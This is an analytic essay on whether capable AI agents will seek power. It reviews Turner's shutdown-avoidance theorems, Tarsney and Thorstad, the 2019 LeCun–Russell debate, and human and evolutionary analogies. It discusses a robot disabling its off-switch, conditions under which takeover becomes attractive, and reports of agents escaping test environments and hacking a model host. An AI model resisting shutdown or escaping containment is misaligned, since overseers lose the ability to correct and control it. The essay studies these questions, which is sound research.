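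One definition of a state's power is how well an agent starting there could do, on average, across many possible reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. An agent stuck in one state forever can expect a reward of 1/2 per step. An agent that can pick the better of two states and stay there can expect 2/3, because the larger of two such random numbers averages 2/3.

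Turner and colleagues define what "most" goals favour by taking any reward function and considering every way of reshuffling its rewards among the states. Suppose going right offers the same arrangement of futures as going left, but with different states, and possibly additional futures. Then, under some further conditions, going right is optimal for at least as many reshufflings as going left.

A similar result applies to agents that maximize their long-run average reward. They tend to end up where they have more final states to choose from. Shutdown is a single state with no exit, so agents would avoid it under most reward functions. In Pac-Man, for example, an agent would escape the nearest ghost under most reward functions, although few of them resemble the game's actual score.

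Turner and colleagues wrote partly in response to critics who thought that fears of power-seeking AI come from imagining machines with human instincts. Their proofs depend on the layout of the environment and not on instincts, but they assume that the agent is optimal.

### Two doors and three outcomes

A simple example shows how much depends on that assumption. An agent chooses between two doors. The left door leads to outcome A, and the right door leads to a room where the agent can choose B or C. The agent values the three outcomes at 3, 2 and 1 in some order, which gives six possible assignments.

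A maximizer takes the right-hand door whenever B or C is worth 3, which happens in four of the six orders. A satisficer accepts any outcome that is good enough. Suppose it picks at random among outcomes worth at least 2. In the two orders where A is worth 1, both acceptable outcomes are on the right, so it must go right. In the other four, there is one acceptable outcome behind each door, so it goes right half the time. On average, it goes right in 2 + (4 × ½) = 4 of the six orders, as often as the maximizer.

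An agent that chooses only by the outcomes' values will pick A, B and C equally often across the six orders, so it will go right two-thirds of the time on average. This is true even of an agent that always picks the worst outcome. If the room on the right held nine outcomes, such an agent would go right nine-tenths of the time on average.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) calls the property behind this result retargetability. Loosely, an agent is retargetable if changing what it values changes what it does. The exact condition is stricter. Whenever an assignment of values sends the agent to the smaller set of outcomes, some swap of those values must send it to the larger set. If there are always *n* such swaps, and they never produce the same assignment twice, then at least *n* times as many assignments favour the larger set as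 favour the smaller one. For the maximizer at the doors, *n* is two, because A's value can be swapped with B's or C's.

The result does not apply to the rule "always take the left door." An agent following this rule goes left in all six orders, so swapping values never changes its choice.

Some satisficers also don't favour the path with more options. Suppose an agent looks behind the left door first and takes the first outcome worth at least 2. A meets this standard in four orders, so the agent goes left in those four and right in only two. Its values affect what it does, but searching left first makes it take the narrower path in most orders.

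| Value of A | Values of B and C | Maximizer | Random acceptable outcome | First acceptable outcome, left first | Always left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 and 1 | Left | Right half the time | Left | Left |
| 2 | 3 and 1 | Right | Right half the time | Left | Left |
| 1 | 3 and 2 | Right | Right | Right | Left |
| Average share going right | | 4/6 | 4/6 | 2/6 | 0 |

Each row with values stands for two of the six orders. Whether a satisficer tends towards power therefore depends on how it finds its options.

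Whether a random agent favors going right also depends on what it randomizes. An agent that chooses an outcome at random goes right two-thirds of the time, but one that tosses a coin between the doors goes right only half the time. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a random destination and turning the steering wheel at random.

### Where habits and heuristics fall

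Some human behaviour is close to the fixed rule. A commuter who drives to the old office on the first day of a new job is acting like the agent that always goes left. Allport's rats did the same when they kept to a long path for a time after learning an easier one.

Some agents' choices change with what they value, but they value only their next action. Turner and Tadepalli use the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player's first move can be up, down, left, right or a jump. Suppose that every first move except down kills the player. If an agent values the moves themselves, most ways of assigning those values will favour one of the four deadly moves. If it values where it ends up, most will favour going down, because a living player can reach far more places. The tendency towards power therefore depends on valuing results. For example, someone who enjoys arguing for its own sake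 has less reason to seek office than someone who wants a law changed.

Learned heuristics can make this step from acts to results, as the baby's liking for juice does in shard theory. If the child had learned to like toys instead of juice, she would make different plans, but pocket money would help with either. She is retargetable over outcomes, at least in the loose sense, even though she never calculates what is best overall. So an agent built from heuristics can have a reason to seek power, provided its heuristics favor plans based on their outcomes.

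The agent also has to be able to find the plans. DQN, an early deep-learning program for Atari games, never learned to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so changing the rewards could not get it any further. Go-Explore, a later method, explores well enough to reach the rest of the game. Turner and Tadepalli suspect that more impressive methods will generally be more retargetable, since people want systems they can direct to many tasks. If so, we can infer little about a stronger agent from a weak one's lack of interest in power.

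The AI researcher Richard Ngo describes six abilities that together would make an agent goal-directed enough to seek influence as a means:

- self-awareness, or understanding that it is part of the world and affects it;
- planning, which includes considering long sequences of actions;
- concern with consequences when it chooses between plans;
- scale, or sensitivity to effects that are far away or far in the future;
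- coherence, so that its parts work towards one plan;
- flexibility in changing the plan when circumstances change.

Ngo treats each of these abilities as a matter of degree. People can plan for decades but often don't. They keep promises that no longer benefit them, and they want both to lose weight and to eat cake. A navigation program takes some account of consequences, because it reroutes drivers around traffic, but it has almost none of the other abilities. An AI system might have much more of some abilities than people do and much less of others. In an example from Carlsmith, an excellent planner with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to acquire more computing power and use it.

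Even an agent with all six abilities might not seek power, because that also depends on its goals. For instance, it might want above all to remain under human direction.

### Options that power does not rank

The two doors are an easy case because the right side plainly offers more. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) examines harder cases. It assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility but that we know almost nothing about its goals. If one position lets the agent do everything another does and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the position extends what the agent can do in every direction, as extra money might, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will even accept a small risk to reach it.

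Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. A shield lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving an equal chance of each of the other three. A lever lets the agent raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

An agent that is easy to please values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0. The shield lets it guarantee an outcome it likes, while the lever gives it only a 5/6 chance of one. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. The lever gives it a 1/2 chance of success and the shield only 1/3. We cannot say which device an agent will probably prefer unless we know which kind of agent it is. Tarsney uses a general version of this example to prove that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose.

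People face similar choices between kinds of power. Someone who would be happy in most kinds of life may want a small, secure farm, while someone who would be happy only as head of a government needs a career that may well fail. Only the second looks ambitious, but both want more control over their future.

Tarsney makes an exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for a maximizer, and coming close is nearly as good. The thesis therefore predicts more about an AI system with a real chance of controlling nearly everything than about one among many rivals, for which grabbing power is risky and rules out a quiet life. Carlsmith similarly concludes that if a takeover is easy and there are many ways to do it, fear of failure no longer matters and scruples about any particular method matter less, so even a weak desire for the results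 could be enough to motivate one.

An agent can also seek power without taking it from others. In Tarsney's example, a group of very meek friends order a pizza, and each would accept whatever toppings another suggested, so each has absolute power over the order. Seeking power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and will not defer to one another.

### Objections to counting goals

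Thorstad argues that the theorems of Turner and colleagues do not establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. An agent may avoid shutdown to keep its options open without trying to disempower anyone. Power in the theorems means being well placed to reach one's goals, which could include helping humanity or saving whales. Citing the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, Thorstad adds that disempowering humans could close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Thorstad is right that the link to disempowerment is unproven, since Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents will gather resources at others' expense and concede that they do not yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers others.

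He also argues that an engineer could reverse the counting argument by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If the network is big enough, most reshufflings of the rewards favour going there, so by the logic of the theorems, agents should go to Dreamland.

A natural reply is that a sophisticated agent would see that these states are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply but points out that accepting it means no longer simply counting states. One then has to know which differences the agent cares about, and the layout of the environment does not provide that information. The objection is weaker against the ordinary observation that money and survival help with many different projects, because those projects really do differ.

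Thorstad's third objection is that an actual agent acts on the values it has, so we learn little about it by reshuffling them. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he places on these two acts would make him a robber, but that does not mean he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes creates many more reshufflings that favour crime, but does not make him more likely to commit one. In his view, a capable AI system with reasonably good training could likewise learn decent values reliably.

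Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They acknowledge that some reshufflings may be more likely than others and that designers try to specify good rewards, but say it may still be hard to find rewards that do not encourage harmful power-seeking. Tarsney, responding to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper, concedes that an agent might be averse to power, but argues that if we know nothing about its values, it is just as likely to be attracted to power, and that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is reason enough to worry.

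The disagreement is therefore largely about how much we know. Thorstad's confidence rests partly on conversations with language models. When he gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up research. This shows that the model could recognize an unacceptable plan, but it is weaker evidence of what an agent will do during a long task. Researchers have to test that by watching agents act.

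Turner later warned, with Tadepalli, that a trained agent may not want the reward that shaped it, so reshuffling the rewards is not the same as reshuffling the agent's goals. They speculate that different rewards would still produce different goals, much as altering a person's reward circuitry would presumably change their priorities. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats power-seeking as proven or measured in certain formal and experimental settings, but leaves open whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as a loss at all.

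## What the human case can and cannot show

Humans run adaptations, seek power in many settings, and often have practical reasons to do so. It is tempting to conclude that capable AI agents will seek power as well. The argument for this has five steps:

1. Humans run on adaptations and heuristics, and do not maximize any single quantity.
2. Humans seek power across many settings.
3. They do so because power is useful and they are competent enough to find that out.
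4. Capable trained agents will share that cause.
5. They too will therefore develop broad instrumental drives, meaning tendencies to gain or keep power across many tasks and settings, including new ones.

The evidence supports the first two steps, although far more people want respect and independence than want command over others. These steps are enough to conclude that a mind doesn't have to be a maximizer to seek power widely, since humans do so without being maximizers. But to predict what other minds will do, we need to know why humans seek power and whether those minds share the cause. If the cause is specific to human ancestry, we can infer little about AI from human ambition.

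### Dominance in a social species

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our history. Among our often violent primate ancestors, intelligence helped individuals gain rank and reproduce. But intelligence, like horns, helps an animal dominate others without making it want to. That desire came from natural selection. AI systems have not gone through natural selection, so LeCun and Zador expect their intelligence to serve whatever goals people set.

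LeCun and Zador compare animals and conclude that dominance-seeking has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, but they live mostly alone and the females do not seek dominance. LeCun and Zador add that the people who seek positions of power are rarely the smartest.

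LeCun later developed this last point in posts that Futurism quotes. He says political, business and military leaders often have advisers who are smarter than they are, so he sees no reason to feel threatened by leading smarter machines. He thinks evolution gave humans inborn drives for both dominance and submission, and that AI assistants will have the submissive kind.

Elephants are good evidence that intelligence alone does not produce a drive to dominate. Males and females are presumably about equally intelligent, but only the sex that gains more from dominance fights for it. A commenter on *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans*, a reply to LeCun, instead concludes from such cases that animals usually dominate others to get food or mates. That may explain why the behaviour evolved, but it doesn't show that a bull elephant seeks dominance because he has worked out that it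 leads to food or mates.

The comparison between people is weaker. LeCun and Zador give no data for it, and even if they are right, it shows only that people differ in ambition for reasons other than intelligence. If average intelligence is enough to discover that money and position are useful, extra intelligence need not make anyone want them more. Similarly, nearly everyone buys food because they understand that shops sell it, but clever people don't buy it more often than others.

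### Resources without rank

LeCun and Zador's explanation also covers only dominance, which is one kind of power. Solitary animals gather resources too. A squirrel buries nuts for the winter without needing to outrank other squirrels, and an orangutan that lives alone still has to find fruit. A human hermit would want tools, firewood and a store of food.

The squirrel's hoarding is presumably inborn, so it is not evidence that reasoning leads to accumulation. But it shows that a creature can accumulate things without the instincts of a hierarchical species. Gathering resources can also do great harm to others without any urge to dominate them. A company that clears a forest to plant oil palms destroys the orangutans' home, though nobody in the company wants to rank above an orangutan. Even if AI systems have no urge to dominate, they might still compete with people for resources.

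### The debate of 2019

The article set off a public argument on Facebook, preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied with a simple mathematical model in which a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a human will switch the robot off first, and the robot has a button that disables the human. If the robot leaves the human alone, it delivers the coffee 99% of the time, and if it presses the button, it always does. Because only the coffee counts, the best plan is to press the button, even for a robot with no hatred, ambition or survival instinct.

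Zador objected that real people would retaliate, so attacking them would rarely be the best plan. He compared Russell's solution to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, which is correct but not the natural answer. He added that an all-powerful robot could protect its off switch with a force field and leave people unharmed. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things we want to avoid.

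LeCun's main reply was that designers would have to be extraordinarily stupid to give a powerful machine an objective like fetching coffee without safeguards. He compared this to building a car without brakes. He said designers could add terms to the objective that rule out bad behaviour, and change it when new problems appeared. He also pointed out that the robot's reason to preserve itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee.

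Small changes to Russell's model show what each side gets right. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and pressing the button subtracts 0.02, either because people may retaliate or because the designers added a penalty. The robot no longer presses the button, because doing so gains it only 0.01. But if it can lock the kitchen door to keep the human out, at a loss of only 0.001, it will, so the designers have to think of the door as well as the button. Another participant, Richard Mallah, argued more generally that there are too many exceptions to write each one into the objective, and that companies have strong incentives to sell AI before it is safe enough.

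Both sides cited Facebook. LeCun, who worked there, said the company had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier, which he saw as normal correction of a flawed objective. Russell took the case as evidence that capable people do give powerful systems the wrong objective. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who moderated, thought the core disagreement was whether people can close the gap between what they want and what their machines pursue. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell was unwilling to take even that risk with human survival. Bengio also worried that as agents become more powerful, their mistakes do more damage and leave less time for correction.

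LeCun argued that instrumental goals motivate much more weakly than inborn ones, and asked how else one could explain why orangutans do not dominate each other. But an animal that lives alone has little to gain from dominating others. A better test would be an animal that would benefit from dominance, could understand this, and still did not pursue it. In people, at least, instrumental goals can be strong. Many of the biggest lottery winners stopped working, which suggests that they had spent years working for the wages.

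Alex Turner, who was then trying to prove theorems about power-seeking, later called the debate really confused. Something other than evolution might produce a survival instinct in AI, although the article's subtitle suggests that AI has none because it never needed to evolve. Turner did think the article was right to ask why an objective chosen by people must favour seeking power. He often agreed with Russell and Bengio, but he thought neither side saw the question they should have been debating. That question is how likely it is that seeking power is the best policy, or that the agent learns to do it, in a given environment and given one's beliefs about the agent's likely objectives. This criticism seems fair. Russell's robot shows that a machine can have reason to disable people without human instincts, and Zador's objections show that it often won't, but neither establishes how often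 to expect it.

LeCun has not become more worried since 2019, when he could still say that essentially no AI system was autonomous. By autumn 2026, agents had broken out of their test environments, and OpenAI's had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents had done exactly what people asked, and blamed badly designed containment. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), suggests that instrumental goals, such as staying in operation and gaining control, may explain some recent misbehaviour by AI systems.

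The two explanations are compatible. An agent that breaks out of its test environment to complete a task is doing what people asked in a way they did not intend. Bengio adds that AI models learn from human writing, in which self-preservation and control are common themes. So AI systems may pick up some human ambition by imitation, even though they never evolved.

### Ngo's difficulty

Richard Ngo points out that it is hard to tell how much of people's pursuit of influence comes from reasoning about larger goals, because evolution also gave them useful short-term drives, including a drive towards power itself. This limits what we can infer from our own experience of earning and saving money for later use, which makes it easy to imagine a more intelligent agent doing the same thing better.

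A young lawyer works late every night to become a partner in her firm. She says she wants the money for her children's education, and she may be right. But someone with an inherited desire for rank might work the same hours and give the same explanation. Asking her won't settle which motive she has, because people don't always know why they want things.

Some invented probabilities show why one person's ambition, or even everyone's, is weak evidence about why people seek power. Suppose we are undecided between two hypotheses. The first is that people seek power largely because they learn that it is useful. The second is that inherited drives cause nearly all power-seeking. If the first is true, we are 99% likely to see people seeking power across many settings. If the second is true, we are still 90% likely to see it, because a species with a strong desire for rank would behave in much the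 same way.

We start by giving each hypothesis a probability of 50%. After seeing that people do seek power, the probability that usefulness is the main reason becomes

(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 0.524.

The observation has moved us from 50% to about 52%. Someone who began at 20% would end at about 22%.

Observing more ambitious people adds little evidence, because individual politicians and bankers are not independent cases. They all belong to one species and share most of their evolutionary history, so if an inherited drive explains the ambition of the first thousand, it probably explains that of the next thousand too.

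### What better evidence would look like

More useful evidence would be behaviour that we would expect from reasoning but not from an inherited drive. Such behaviour would have three features:

- People pursue a means so new that natural selection cannot have built a want for it.
- They use it for an end that has nothing to do with rank.
- They give it up once it stops being useful.

Each feature is weak evidence alone, but a drive for power would be unlikely to produce all three together. A new means can trigger an old desire, as saccharin does. A person with a selfless aim may also enjoy the admiration it brings, and someone may give up a position because it has become tiring.

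Suppose the parents of children with a rare disease learn how drug regulation works, raise money and win seats on a government committee. They do this quietly, so that few people know who they are. When the regulator approves a treatment, they resign and give away the remaining money. Their love for their children is inborn, but an inherited desire for rank does not explain why they wanted the seats or why they left.

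Suppose, again using invented numbers, we think there is a 60% chance that behaviour like this would be common if people seek power largely because it is useful, and a 10% chance if they seek it almost entirely because of inherited drives.

| Observation | Probability if usefulness is the main reason | Probability if inherited drives do nearly all the work | Belief in usefulness, starting from 50% |
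|---|---|---|---|
| People seek power across many settings | 99% | 90% | 52% |
| People commonly take up new means for ends unrelated to rank, and drop them when they stop being useful | 60% | 10% | 86% |

If researchers looked for this behaviour and found it rare, our belief in usefulness would fall from 50% to about 31%. Finding it common would raise that belief.

Some evidence suggests, but does not prove, that people want money and power partly for what they provide. Prisoners of war used cigarettes as money, and most people lose interest in a worthless currency. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *It's All About Control*, people with plenty of choices strive less for power. People may therefore want power partly to control their own lives, though the desire for control may itself be inborn.

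Cases where people keep their power are harder to interpret. If the parents stayed on the committee after the approval, they might have come to enjoy their influence or found another disease to work on. Power helps with so many aims that a person who reasons well will often have a new use for it. Giving up power is therefore stronger evidence that someone sought it through reasoning than keeping it is evidence that a drive led them to it.

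### Power that serves no purpose

Experiments can also remove the usefulness of power and test whether people still want it. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013) had participants decide whether to keep control of a project or delegate it to a partner. They first found the point at which a participant was indifferent between the two options, each of which then amounted to a lottery with specific odds and prizes. Later, the participant valued the same two lotteries without any mention of control or delegation.

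If people cared only about the results, they should have valued the lottery from keeping control and the lottery from delegating equally. On average, they valued the one from delegating 16.7% more, which means they had been willing to accept a worse lottery to stay in control. The difference grew with the stakes, so they were not just placing a small fixed value on being in charge. But participants' own earnings depended on the project, so they may have wanted independence more than power over their partner.

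*The Allures of Power* (Gidseg, 2025) removed that motive. Each player started with $12.30 and could spend up to $2 on the power to change a partner's earnings. Spending more gave the player a wider range of amounts to choose from. In another version, players could change only the partner's points, which were worth nothing.

Players often bought a wider range than they used, and many paid as much for control over worthless points as for control over real money. They did so whether or not the partner would learn about their power, so a wish for recognition does not seem to explain the result. Gidseg concludes that many people value having discretion over others for its own sake. Some may have bought power because the experiment offered little else to do and $2 is a small price, but usefulness cannot explain why anyone would pay to control worthless points.

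People probably seek power partly because it is useful, since they quickly take up new resources that serve their existing aims. But some people also want control when it brings them nothing else, and nobody has measured how much each motive contributes to ambition outside the laboratory. We therefore cannot use the strength of human ambition to estimate how strongly a mind without inherited drives would seek power.

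### The opposite inference

Some people find the human case reassuring because most humans don't try to dominate everyone else, and most care at least somewhat about other people. If the most capable minds we know are mostly like this, they argue, perhaps capable AI will be too.

In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), the psychologist Steven Pinker comes close to this view. He writes that stories of AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He sees despots and serial killers as products of natural selection in one species of primate. He finds it telling that few technologists consider whether AI might develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate.

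Gidseg's experiment gives this view some support, because consistent malice was unusual even among people who enjoy control over others. Only 10% of players used the power they bought solely to lower their partners' earnings. Another 28% never lowered them, and 24% bought power at most once. The largest group, 37%, sometimes raised and sometimes lowered their partners' earnings, but did slightly more good than harm overall.

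But the reassuring inference from humans to AI has the same weakness as the alarming one. People may be considerate because of inherited sympathy, upbringing, law or fear that others will punish them. Foragers restrain their would-be leaders, and LeCun himself said in the 2019 debate that education and laws correct people's inborn objectives. An AI system might lack some of these restraints, or be powerful enough to ignore them. And if goals are separate from intelligence, as Pinker argues, we can't expect intelligence to bring kindness any more than a desire to conquer.

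LeCun's comparison with clever advisers has a similar problem. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he predicts that AI systems will work like a staff of research assistants, and that people will remain their boss even if the assistants are better at research. People could give AI this role, but the human example doesn't show that AI would keep to it, because human advisers have salaries, reputations and families to protect, and usually could not seize control if they tried. Even so, some advisers do replace their leaders. LeCun also compares the relationship to that between a professor and a doctoral student, but acknowledges that the student is supposed to become independent eventually.

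Humans show that a mind built from heuristics can seek power in many settings, and that an intelligent mind can live among others without trying to rule them. Because these examples come from one species, they show that such minds are possible but not how common they are among all the minds people could build.

We can predict power-seeking in AI from human ambition only if we have evidence that people seek power because of something the AI shares, such as goals that more resources would help it achieve and the ability to make long plans. Predicting restraint from human decency requires evidence that the AI has acquired what restrains people, and that these restraints will still work if the AI becomes much more powerful than those around it. Both predictions depend on what the AI learns in training and on the situation it acts in.

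## Where training differs from evolution

Alex Turner says that any argument by analogy from one system to another holds only if the same mechanism produces the outcome in both. For example, an analog computer can simulate a spring because similar equations describe both.

One reply to Turner was that nobody understands general intelligence well enough to say which parts of the human case carry over to AI. That is a good reason to be uncertain, but it doesn't make the analogy more reliable. Researchers looking for a shared mechanism also disagree about whether to compare training with evolution or with what a person learns in one lifetime.

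### Evolution or a lifetime as the model for training

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare AI training to evolution in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that evolution shaped people only for reproduction, yet people happily use condoms, so we should not expect training to give an AI the goals its developers intended. Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) paraphrases the general claim: knowing that selection or training produced a mind tells us little about what it will want in other circumstances. It would have been very hard to predict that people would like ice cream or that peacocks would grow such large tails. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of the book, objects that such arguments are not based on evidence.

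Quintin Pope, who developed shard theory with Turner, prefers the second comparison. In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, Pope points out that evolution influenced people's values only indirectly. It acted on genes, which shaped how the brain learns and its reward circuits, and each person then acquired values from experience.

| | Evolution as training | A lifetime as training |
|---|---|---|
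| Process that does the shaping | Natural selection | Learning in the brain |
| What the process changes | Genes | Connections between brain cells |
| Signal that guides it | Reproductive success | Inborn rewards, such as sweetness or company |
| What corresponds to the trained agent | A human being | A person with values learned from experience |
| Prediction about AI | Its goals will be hard to foresee from the training signal | Its values will resemble what earned reward |

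Pope's main reason is that training changes an AI's thinking directly. The usual method, gradient descent, adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that produce the AI's behaviour, much as learning adjusts the brain. Evolution can affect thinking only through genes. Researchers can also observe and experiment on human learning, while the details of human evolution are uncertain. Pope at first gave human learning about 60% of the weight in predicting how an AI's values will relate to its training, and evolution about 4%. The rest went to other sources, including results from machine learning, which Pope later weighted much more heavily.

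Pope also argues that evolution had almost no chance of making people want to spread their genes. Our ancestors had no concept of inclusive fitness, so they did not differ in how much they valued it, and selection cannot favour a trait that doesn't vary. A language model, by contrast, processes text about human values throughout its training.

People's values resemble what they found rewarding earlier in life. Someone who grew up fond of dogs, for example, would probably not get rid of dogs after gaining great power. But Pope does not claim that learners end up pursuing reward itself. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest possible pleasure but killed a family member.

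Neither comparison by itself implies that AI will develop broad instrumental drives. If training resembles evolution, an AI may end up with strange goals, but it will seek power only if power would help it reach those goals and it acts on that. If training resembles a lifetime of learning, the AI's drives depend on what earns reward. People probably have inborn rewards for company and respect, which may explain much of their ambition. An AI rewarded for repairing software may learn in a similar way but lack that source of ambition. By Turner's test, human ambition is evidence about such an AI only to the extent that it comes from people learning that money and influence help them.

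Pope counts billions of people as evidence about how learning shapes values, but these cases are not independent because nearly all people inherited similar reward systems.

### Replies to Pope

Pope extended the argument in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). The "sharp left turn" is a predicted sudden jump in AI abilities that makes the methods that had kept AI systems in line with human intentions stop working. People who expect it often point to how quickly humans progressed after millions of years of slow evolution.

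Pope attributes the jump in human capabilities to culture. If a brain updates twice per second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, but before culture, nearly everything it learned died with it. Once people could pass on even a small part of what they knew, progress became far faster. AI developers don't discard billions of learning steps each time they adjust the learning process, so Pope sees no reason to expect a jump in AI from the same cause.

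The essay also rejects the idea that evolution "trained" people in the ancestral environment and then "deployed" them in the modern one. A person born today has a fresh brain that learns in modern surroundings. A taste for ice cream therefore does not show how an already trained system will behave when its surroundings change. This argument holds for learned tastes, but the inborn liking for sweetness still shows how a fixed tendency can outlast its purpose.

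The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought Pope had claimed too much. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), he imagines a history in which civilization took millions of years to develop and people consciously pursued their genetic fitness. Mowshowitz argues that this history would have been reassuring about AI, so what actually happened must be at least slightly worrying. Pope answered that such a history is close to impossible, because the way evolution works made the real outcome nearly certain, whether or not minds in general have any tendency to develop like this. Mowshowitz replied that most people don't find this obvious until they look at the human example.

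Mowshowitz and Pope may disagree only slightly. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the human outcome was 99% likely if such a general tendency exists and 95% likely if it doesn't. Someone who thought the tendency was 50% likely to exist should then raise that to 51%. This is some evidence, as Mowshowitz says, but very little, as Pope says. The evidence is stronger for anyone who doubts Pope's explanation of human history.

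Mowshowitz's other objection matters more for the question of power. If an AI's values depend on the details of its training, that isn't reassuring, because developers keep training more capable systems on new data with new techniques. Pope's comparison is a reason to study the training, but it doesn't show that the training will go well.

Some people also doubt that training resembles human learning so closely. In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman notes that a deep network has separate phases of training and use, whereas people seem to learn all the time. Training a broadly capable model also takes much of the internet's text, far more than anyone could read.

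A later comment on Pope's 2023 essay raises the case of models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer. A long chain, like an animal's life, involves a lot of work between one adjustment and the next. Another reader replied that training can reward or penalize the reasoning itself, while evolution has no access to what an animal saw or learned. The model also keeps what it learned from human text instead of starting over. The comparison with evolution becomes closer if developers reward only the final answer.

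### Genes and parameters

Natural selection had to build the human brain using a genome of about three billion DNA letters, or roughly 750 megabytes, and could add only a few bits of information per generation. For each batch of text, gradient descent calculates how a small change in each of a model's billions or trillions of parameters would affect its predictions. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), part of the online material for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares infer that natural selection favours simple solutions much more strongly than gradient descent does. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends, and genes that made them real friends were a simple way to achieve this. Gradient descent can instead build a huge number of conversational patterns into a model, so the model can behave in a friendly way without being a real friend.

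A general desire for status can guide people in thousands of situations that a genome could never list. A large network has room for many separate habits, such as asking for more memory when a program runs out, and can learn them without developing a general desire for resources. Training, which adjusts the network directly, is therefore less likely than evolution to produce a built-in drive for power. But it is also less likely to produce built-in honesty and kindness, which keep many people from taking power when they would gain from it.

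Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent still has some bias towards simple solutions. If thousands of different training tasks all reward an agent for gathering resources, one general tendency may be easier to learn than thousands of separate habits. The variety of tasks that makes an agent useful could then also broaden its drives.

### Rivals, bodies and short runs

Our ancestors competed with other people for mates, allies and rank. Most AI training rewards a model for predicting text or completing tasks, not for ranking above other agents. Task training is therefore much less likely than human evolution was to produce a desire for dominance or status. Developers could change this by training agents in contests that reward one for controlling another. Even without rivals, training could produce a drive for resources, since success at an ordinary task may depend on money, computing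 time or access to files.

Some people have suggested raising AI systems in simulated tribes to give them humanlike values. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt this would work, because even a second run of evolution from the jellyfish stage would almost certainly produce different creatures. By the same reasoning, AI systems raised in a simulated tribe might not develop the human desire for rank.

Our ancestors also had bodily reasons to accumulate resources. People get hungry every day, feel cold and pain, and have to survive many winters, so stored food and allies are nearly always useful. An AI doesn't get hungry or have to find its own electricity. It therefore lacks several inborn reasons to hoard supplies or fear being switched off, which makes a drive for survival or resources less likely.

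Having a body may also restrain humans by helping them sympathize with others. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that our ancestors learned to predict other people by using their own brains as models. This may be why we wince when someone drops a rock on their toe. An AI has no nerves that signal pain, so it must learn about human suffering from the outside and may never develop human-like sympathy.

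Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a robot arm works without the blood and soft skin that human arms need. Similarly, a machine might gather resources effectively without hunger or fear. Without a body, it lacks some causes of power-seeking, but power is still useful to it.

A forager's good reputation could bring benefits for decades, but in much of AI training, the agent loses everything it has gained when each task ends. Money left over at the end adds nothing to its score, so the agent has no reason to build up a reserve for unknown future needs. Training on many short tasks therefore makes a general drive to accumulate less likely.

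Long tasks weaken this effect. An agent that runs a simulated business for a year could benefit from savings, useful contacts and spare computing power, just as a human owner would. The agent loses these resources when the run ends, but training can reinforce the habit of acquiring them, so the agent could learn to accumulate resources in general.

### Designers who can retrain

*One very crucial advantage we have over evolution is that our goals* points out that developers can choose an AI's training data and decide which of its actions to reward. Evolution only sets up a person's reward circuits, which then run for a lifetime on whatever that person encounters. If the person is learning the wrong thing, evolution cannot supply better examples or withdraw a mistaken reward.

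Our ancestors evolved without ice cream, so selection had no opportunity to act against a craving for it. Developers, by contrast, can penalize an unwanted tendency once they notice it, as Pope argues in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. For instance, they could give an agent tasks in which it can obtain access it doesn't need, and lower its score each time it does so.

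Training should be less likely than evolution to produce broad drives, as long as developers notice them and want to remove them. But a company may like an agent that collects more information and permissions than it needs, because that agent finishes more jobs. The agent may also learn to hold back only in situations similar to those where it was penalized. Mowshowitz doubts that an outer process could supervise an inner one that is better at the relevant tasks.

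### Ambition learned from human text

An AI might also pick up ambition from human writing, where, as Bengio noted, control and self-preservation are common themes. Turner's test does not rule this out, since nobody is claiming that AI would become ambitious the way people did.

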